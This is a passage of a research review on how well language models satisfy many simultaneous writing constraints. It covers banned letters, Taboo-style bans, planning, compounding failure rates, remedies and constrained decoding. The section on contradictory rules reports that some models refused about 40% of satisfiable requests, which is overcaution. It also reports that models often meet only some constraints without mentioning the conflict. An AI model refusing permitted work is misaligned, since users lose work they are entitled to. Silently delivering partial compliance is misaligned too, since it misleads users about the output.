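Vasileva's models avoided a single banned word 98% of the time but a single banned letter only 47% of the time. A banned word often has a close substitute, while a banned letter rules out many words at every step. *Gatsby Without the 'E'* (2025) puts "e" at roughly 12% of the letters in English text. If letters were independent, an ordinary 50-word text with 240 letters would avoid "e" about once in 20 trillion attempts (0.88²⁴⁰). Vasileva's banned letters were somewhat less common than "e", ranking fifth to fifteenth in frequency.

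Results varied widely around the 47% average. Over the whole benchmark, including requests with several rules, Llama 3.1 405B used the banned letter in 511 of its texts, Claude 4.7 Opus in 72 and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test, in only eight. Another 50 GPT-5.5 responses failed because they were refusals whose explanations contained the letter.

In 70.6% of the texts that broke the letter ban, the first violation came in the first fifth of the text. Vasileva concludes that models break the rule at the start or not at all, rather than getting gradually worse at following it. But a model that was equally likely to break the rule at every word would produce a similar pattern, because frequent violations make an early first one likely.

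Word bans are much harder to obey when the banned word is the obvious one to use. In an example from *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), models asked for the capital of France and told not to say "Paris" still answer "Paris" remarkably often. When the model failed, the instruction had lowered the banned word's probability much less than when it complied, or not at all, and had sometimes raised it.

In the game of Taboo, a player has to describe a target without using the words that come to mind first. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 194 Italian cards. Each card bans several words, and the rules also ban any word with the same root. When the models weren't told the banned words, they produced valid descriptions for only 25% to 34% of the cards. When they were told, Gemma 3 4B succeeded on 91.2%, and gpt-oss-20b on 97.4% with reasoning and 72.2% without.

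With reasoning, gpt-oss-20b's only violations were related forms of the banned words, never the banned words themselves. Masking both the banned words and their related forms lowered its score to 92.3%, because the model sometimes revealed the target word, which neither the prompt nor the mask ruled out.

To obey a ban on a category, a model must recognise every member, including those the prompt doesn't name. Chen, Li and colleagues tested such bans in 2022 with COGNAC, a benchmark that draws its categories from the databases WordNet and Wikidata. For example, a model might have to write about vehicles without mentioning any car. GPT-3 often failed. To reduce these failures, the researchers had the model first produce terms for the banned category, then used those terms to adjust its token probabilities.

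LexInstructEval doesn't update this result, because its bans apply to strings and Ren and colleagues don't report them separately. The nearest recent evidence is the Taboo study, where the reasoning model avoided the listed words but not all the words related to them. Small closed categories are easier to avoid. Vasileva's models avoided all ten digits 99% of the time, since they could write any number as a word.

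### Does the need to plan predict failure?

*CTGBench*, a Stanford course paper by Weng, Weng and Cheng, tests whether models break rules because they don't plan ahead. It divides rules into three types. A local rule depends only on the next token and the text just before it, such as starting every word with "A". A global rule depends on the whole text, such as using exactly 20 words. A mixed rule combines a local rule with a global one. If a lack of planning causes the failures, models should break global rules more often than local ones.

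The table shows the share of 1,837 prompts each model passed. The last column is the product of the local and global rates, which is the pass rate expected for mixed rules if the two parts fail independently.

| Model | Local | Global | Mixed | Local × global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.9% | 11.1% | 6.2% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.3% | 22.8% | 13.1% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.2% | 15.0% | 13.1% | 8.4% |
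| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.6% | 24.6% | 16.0% | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.2% | 45.2% | 25.1% | 34.4% |

Every model did far worse on global rules, as the planning explanation predicts. The mixed rules add little evidence for or against that explanation, because their pass rates are roughly what two separate rules would produce.

Weng and colleagues also fine-tuned the two Llama models on answers that had passed. Compliance with local rules rose from 41.9% to 61.3% for the smaller model and from 61.3% to 67.5% for the larger one. Compliance with global rules barely changed, rising from 11.1% to 14.4% for the smaller model and falling from 22.8% to 21.5% for the larger. Weng and colleagues take this as a sign that models learn surface patterns from correct examples, but not planning.

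However, many of the global rules require exact counts as well as planning, and models miss these counts partly because they fail to track the total. Other global rules need hardly any planning. In a poem whose lines begin with the letters of "GALAXY", for example, the model only has to track which letter comes next. The outputs were also limited to 512 tokens, which left little room for drafting and counting.

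Models can break local rules for reasons unrelated to planning. One prompt asked for a description of a forest without the letter "e", and the answer began "A forest is", breaking the rule at the second word. Weng and colleagues instead blame "trees" and "dense", which appear later in the sentence.

Vasileva's two hidden-word rules are a better test, because they differ mainly in whether the letters fall at the start or the end of each sentence. The drop from 99% for the start to 39% for the end is strong evidence that the need to plan makes a rule harder when little else changes. But the need to plan is a poor predictor of difficulty across different kinds of rule. Avoiding a letter succeeded only 47% of the time even though it needs little planning, and writing an exact number of sentences succeeded every time even though it depends on the whole text.

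## What happens when several constraints must hold together

A product description may need an exact length, three keywords and a fixed number of paragraphs, and breaking any one of these rules can make it useless. *FollowBench* (2023) was an early benchmark of how well models follow such lists as they grow, and it has five levels of constraints. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues point out in *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) that its set of mixed constraints has only 17 requests at each level and relies on a language model as judge, and that scores sometimes rose as constraints were added. In their own test with five instructions per request, GPT-4o as judge passed 82% of the answers, while programs passed 57%.

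The Constraint Saturation Evaluation, the benchmark behind Vasileva's results in the last two sections, uses up to twelve constraints and verifies them only with programs.

### Up to twelve rules at once

The benchmark has 36 types of rule, such as rules on length, wording, sentence order, numbers and format. Each of its 4,527 prompts gives a topic and one to twelve rules in random order, without advice on how to proceed. The rules are no stricter in long lists than in short ones. For example, when a rule sets an exact word count, the number is always between 40 and 60.

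Rules picked at random often conflict. Six sentences of at least ten words each cannot fit into exactly 50 words, and a required word cannot contain a banned letter. A program therefore discards combinations that it can show to be impossible. It rejected about 32% of random four-rule combinations and 98% of twelve-rule combinations.

The program looks for known kinds of conflict but doesn't produce a text that satisfies each remaining combination, so some impossible requests may have slipped through. For example, one rule requires each sentence to begin with the last word of the previous sentence, and another forbids repeating any word. No text of two or more sentences can satisfy both. Vasileva uses this pair in a separate set of impossible requests, but the published list of checks does not include it. With uniform sampling, the pair would appear in about 4% of prompts with eight rules,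 which is too few to explain the decline described below.

### How fast compliance falls

With a single rule, the 15 models complied 70.7% of the time on average. Each added rule then lowered the per-constraint satisfaction rate by about 8% of its previous value:

per-constraint rate ≈ 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

where k is the number of constraints. Vasileva fitted this formula to the results for one to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points.

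The joint satisfaction rate fell much faster. With eight constraints, models met 40.7% of the constraints, but only 5.7% of outputs met all eight. With twelve, 1.4% met them all. The table gives the per-constraint rates of six models and the number of constraints at which each model's joint rate fell below half.

| Model | 1 rule | 4 rules | 8 rules | 12 rules | Joint rate below half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
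| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 28.0% | 12.1% | 11.6% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.4% | 16.9% | 14.7% | 11.8% | 1 |

Twelve of the 15 models dropped below half at three constraints or fewer. Vasileva concludes that reliable instruction following breaks down beyond five or six constraints, but this is true only of the best two models.

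### Which rules suffer most

Some rules that are easy to satisfy alone become hard when combined with others, while other rules are barely affected. The right-hand column averages over lists of all lengths, but long lists dominate the average because each one contributes more checks.

| Rule | Alone | All list lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |
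| Sentences in alphabetical order of their first words | 91% | 44% |
| Each sentence longer (or each shorter) than the last | 52% | 29% |
| Required words | 98% | 80% |
| Forbidden word | 98% | 90% |
| Banned letter | 47% | 51% |

Exact word counts were among the hardest rules, with a rate of at most 15% over all list lengths.

Vasileva found that, as constraints are added, compliance falls fastest on rules for which models' partial-credit scores are much higher than their full-pass rates. Her explanation is that models must keep track of such a rule throughout the text, which gets harder as other rules take up the same capacity. A forbidden word, by contrast, needs attention only at the few points where it would fit.

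The rule banning a letter is an exception, since it requires attention at every word but compliance with it did not decline. This may be because other rules, such as a 50-word total, shorten the text and leave fewer chances to use the letter.

### Are the failures independent?

Vasileva argues that failures are nearly independent, so the joint rate collapses because the separate success rates multiply.

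Raising the average rate of 40.7% to the eighth power predicts a success rate of 0.08%, about a seventieth of the measured 5.7%. Part of the gap comes from averaging over models before multiplying. GPT-5.5 met 80.2% of constraints at this length, and 0.802⁸ is 17%, but the product is below 1% for most of the other models. Multiplying for each model first and then averaging gives 1.5%.

If rules are selected at random, differences in their difficulty do not explain the rest of the gap, even though some prompts contain mostly easy rules. Suppose half of the rules were trivial and half impossible. The average success rate would be 50%, and the chance of drawing eight trivial rules would be about 0.5⁸, the same as the chance of meeting eight rules that each succeed half the time. Differences between rules can raise the joint rate only if easy rules appear together more often than they would by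 chance. Discarding conflicting combinations may cause some of this clustering.

The joint rate is also higher when rules fail on the same outputs, because more outputs are then left with no failures. Vasileva measured this overlap for 601 pairs of rules with φ, a correlation that is 0 when two rules fail independently and 1 when they always fail together. The average was 0.067, and 54% of the pairs were within 0.05 of zero. The most strongly linked pairs depend on the same feature of the text. For example, an exact sentence count and an acrostic, in which the first letters of the sentences spell a word, had a φ of 0.50, since one extra sentence breaks both.

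Eight rules form 28 pairs, so even an average correlation of 0.067 can noticeably change the prediction. If every pair had that correlation, the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated successes, would raise the prediction for the 15 models from 1.5% to about 2.7%.

| Calculation for eight rules | Joint rate |
|---|---|
| Average rate of all models, multiplied | 0.08% |
| Each model's rate multiplied, then averaged | 1.5% |
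| The same, with a correlation of 0.067 between rules | 2.7% |
| Measured | 5.7% |

The published correlation probably understates how often failures coincide. It is the median over the models for each pair of rules, so it is barely affected by the few models that often fail every rule at once, by refusing or by omitting the tags that mark the answer. In an earlier version of the benchmark, with 30 rules and 14 models, Vasileva found an average correlation of 0.017, with 87% of pairs near zero, so the larger test weakened the evidence for independence. In another task from that earlier work, models selected objects from generated scenes, and φ was 0.89 because a model that misperceived a scene failed most of its rules together.

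### Rules that make each other harder

Rules can make each other harder to meet even when their failures are fully independent. GPT-5.5 met a single rule 98.4% of the time. If adding rules had no effect on that rate, it would satisfy seven at once in 89% of outputs, but it did so in less than half. Most of the decline therefore comes from each rule becoming harder to meet when others are present, and multiplying the lower rates magnifies the loss. Pairwise correlations cannot detect this because they compare failures only in prompts that contain both rules. A better test would compare a rule's success rate with and without a particular second rule, in lists of equal length.

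Harada and colleagues separated the two effects. They gave models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same 216 writing tasks with one to ten compatible instructions. The product of the instructions' success rates when each was given alone differed from the rate at which models followed all ten by 34 percentage points on average. The product of their individual success rates when all ten were given together differed from it by only 2 points.

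In one programming test, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a maximum line length 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 20% of the time when there were five others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 97% to 2%. One of the other rules required a standard licence notice, whose long sentences may have caused many of the violations. A model can obey both rules by breaking the notice into shorter lines, but it would normally copy the text unchanged.

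Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, describe such tension as an important factor in the usual decline. They built a tool that scores how much the instructions in a prompt conflict, and report that its scores explain the trend in performance. Vasileva's checker removes only outright contradictions, so much tension can remain in her prompts.

*LIFT* (2026), which attaches each constraint to one section of a document, offers further support. As constraints were added to other sections, with the number per section held fixed, performance hardly changed for Kimi K3 and fell by 1.5% per step for GPT-5.5, compared with 5.5% for the small GPT-5 nano. For the strongest models, the number of constraints that apply to the same passage seems to matter more than the total in the prompt.

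### Planning, correcting and retrying

Vasileva tested three remedies, each on three models.

The first was an instruction to plan before writing, which she compared with a prompt that allowed the same amount of output but did not ask for a plan. Planning had no consistent effect, and GPT-5.5 did slightly worse, dropping below half at seven constraints instead of eight. Claude 4.7 Opus and DeepSeek V4 Pro already reason at length before answering, so the instruction may have added little for them.

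The second remedy was to ask the model to check and revise its output. This raised the joint rate by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and by 3.7 for GPT-5.5, which could then handle one more constraint. Claude 4.7 Opus did not improve. Elder and colleagues also revised outputs after generation, which raised the instruction-following rate by up to 7 points with two instructions and up to 4 with ten.

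The third was to generate five outputs and count a success if any of them met every constraint. The joint rate rose by at most 22 to 24 points, which was worth up to two more constraints. Independent attempts would have gained more than twice as much. If a model complies with a third of requests, and each new attempt has the same chance, at least one of five succeeds 87% of the time:

1 − (1 − 1/3)⁵ = 0.87

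That would be a gain of 53 points. The five outputs nearly always differed in wording, but the same requests tended to fail each time. A user also needs a verifier to find the compliant output among the five.

Another option is to divide a task into parts with shorter instructions, as *AGENTIF* (2025) suggests. It tests models on agent instructions with about 12 constraints each and finds that they rarely follow very long instructions perfectly. Dividing the task works better for rules about separate parts of a text than for rules about the whole text.

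### How much the output limit matters

The Constraint Saturation Evaluation limited most models to 4,096 tokens, including any reasoning. Claude 4.7 Opus ranked tenth under that limit and second with 16,384 tokens. The published ranking uses the larger limit only for this model. DeepSeek V4 Pro also improved with a larger limit. Its joint rate fell below half at five constraints instead of three, even without an instruction to plan.

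The token limit can itself lower scores as constraints are added, because longer lists of constraints call for more reasoning. If a model runs out of tokens before its answer, the program scores the reasoning instead, and the response fails most of the rules at once. This probably exaggerates the drop for DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which marked their answers with the requested tags in only 73%, 67% and 47% of responses.

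Missing tags can't explain the whole decline, because Llama 3.1 405B used the tags every time and its per-constraint rate still fell from 62.4% to 37.3%. But the thresholds for models that reason at length are best read as what those models achieved within a particular budget.

### Contradictory rules and needless refusals

Another 444 prompts contained rules that provably contradict each other, and no output satisfied every rule in any of these prompts. The table shows how often models followed each side of five contradictions. The figures in parentheses are the success rates for the same rules when given alone.

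| Rule kept more often | Kept | Rule it contradicts | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include certain words | 73–100% (98%) | Avoid a letter they contain | 0–7% (47%) |
| Use no digits | 84–91% (99%) | Include numbers with a given sum | 0% (49%) |
| Alternate short and long sentences | 56% (87%) | Make each sentence longer, or each shorter | 7% (52%) |
| Put animals with "r" in their names in order | 33% (65%) | Avoid the letter "r" | 7% (47%) |
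| Begin each sentence with the last word of the one before | 62% (86%) | Never repeat a word | 2% (47%) |

Vasileva explains each kind of case separately. For the last two, she suggests that a model keeps the rule it has planned for more. A simpler explanation covers all five kinds: models kept the rule they could satisfy more often when it was the only one given. The last two rows rest on only three prompts each.

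When constraints contradict each other, a user would often prefer to be told. *ConInstruct* (2025) reports that commercial models are good at detecting such conflicts but often write a text that meets only some of the constraints, without mentioning the conflict.

Some models make the opposite mistake and refuse requests that passed the compatibility check. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused roughly 40% of these requests, which accounted for about half of their failures. GPT-5.5 refused about 6%, which accounted for 17% of its failures. The Llama models, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite almost never refused. A refusal is at least obvious to the user, who might not notice that a text breaks one rule out of eight.

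### Tools, conversations and long keyword lists

Agents face constraints on what they do as well as on what they write. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 200 tasks that require calling other programs. The constraints limit the number of calls, fix their order, or specify the length, format and content of the final answer. Each task combines seven types of constraint on average. After every step, a program checks the constraints and reports to the model exactly which ones it has broken.

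The table gives results for models that reason before acting. The first column counts tasks that a model solved after correcting any violations, and the second counts only those it solved without a violation.

| Model | Solved, corrections allowed | Solved without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.2% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.5% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.3% | 10.5% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 8.2% |

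No model solved more than 20% of the tasks without a violation. GPT-5.2 broke fewer constraints than Claude Opus 4.6, but Claude Opus 4.6 was better at repairing its violations, correcting 65% of them, while o3 corrected 19% of its own. Models broke resource limits most often by making too many calls, which Ye and colleagues attribute to training that rewards eventual success through trial and error.

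Vasileva notes that this 20% ceiling is close to the low joint rates in her own test, and suggests there is a general limit. But a CCTU task also fails if the model gets the underlying question wrong, so broken constraints explain only part of the low scores.

Conversations that add constraints over several turns are hard for newer models too. In *ComplexIF* (2026), 14 models met 37.5% of individual constraints on average, and only two, both Gemini models, met more than half. By contrast, leading models score near the maximum on IFEval, whose prompts have at most three constraints.

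Long lists of constraints are much easier to satisfy when each one is simple. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Jaroslawicz and colleagues that asked 20 models to include between 10 and 500 keywords. The strongest models held steady at first and then declined more sharply. This result is evidence against a fixed limit of five or six constraints, which Vasileva tentatively compares to the capacity of human working memory. A keyword requirement is satisfied once the word appears, while a word total or a ban on repetition constrains every later sentence.

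### Rules a decoder could take over

Because outputs have a maximum length, a decoder could in principle enforce all 36 rules in the Constraint Saturation Evaluation, but the effort varies greatly:

| What the decoder needs | Examples |
|---|---|
| A small automaton | Forbidden word, letter or digits; required words; exact number of words; acrostic |
| A record of the text so far | No repeated word or pair of words; alphabetical or steadily longer sentences |
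| The solution to a problem | Logic puzzles; putting items in order |

For rules in the last row, the program would have to solve the puzzle itself, which leaves little for the model to do.

The decoder also has to check the rules together. A product automaton does this for the rules in the first row, as long as it stays manageably small. It would also detect a contradictory request before generation starts, so the program could report the contradiction to the user.

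Enforcing some constraints in the decoder could also help the model meet the others. GPT-5.5 meets 80.2% of constraints in lists of eight and 92.9% in lists of three. Suppose a decoder guaranteed five of the eight and the prompt listed only the other three. By simple multiplication, the chance of meeting all eight would rise from 17% (0.802⁸) to 80% (0.929³). The real gain would probably be smaller, because a model that hasn't been told about the enforced rules is more likely to reach a point where they leave it no good way to continue, as in "The old man threw dog ball".

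Vasileva did not test constrained decoding and names it as a next step. Other work has tested it on shorter lists of constraints. In the writing-assistant test described earlier, Ctrl-G always met combinations of up to three required phrases and a word-count range, whereas GPT-4, which had only the instructions, often did not.
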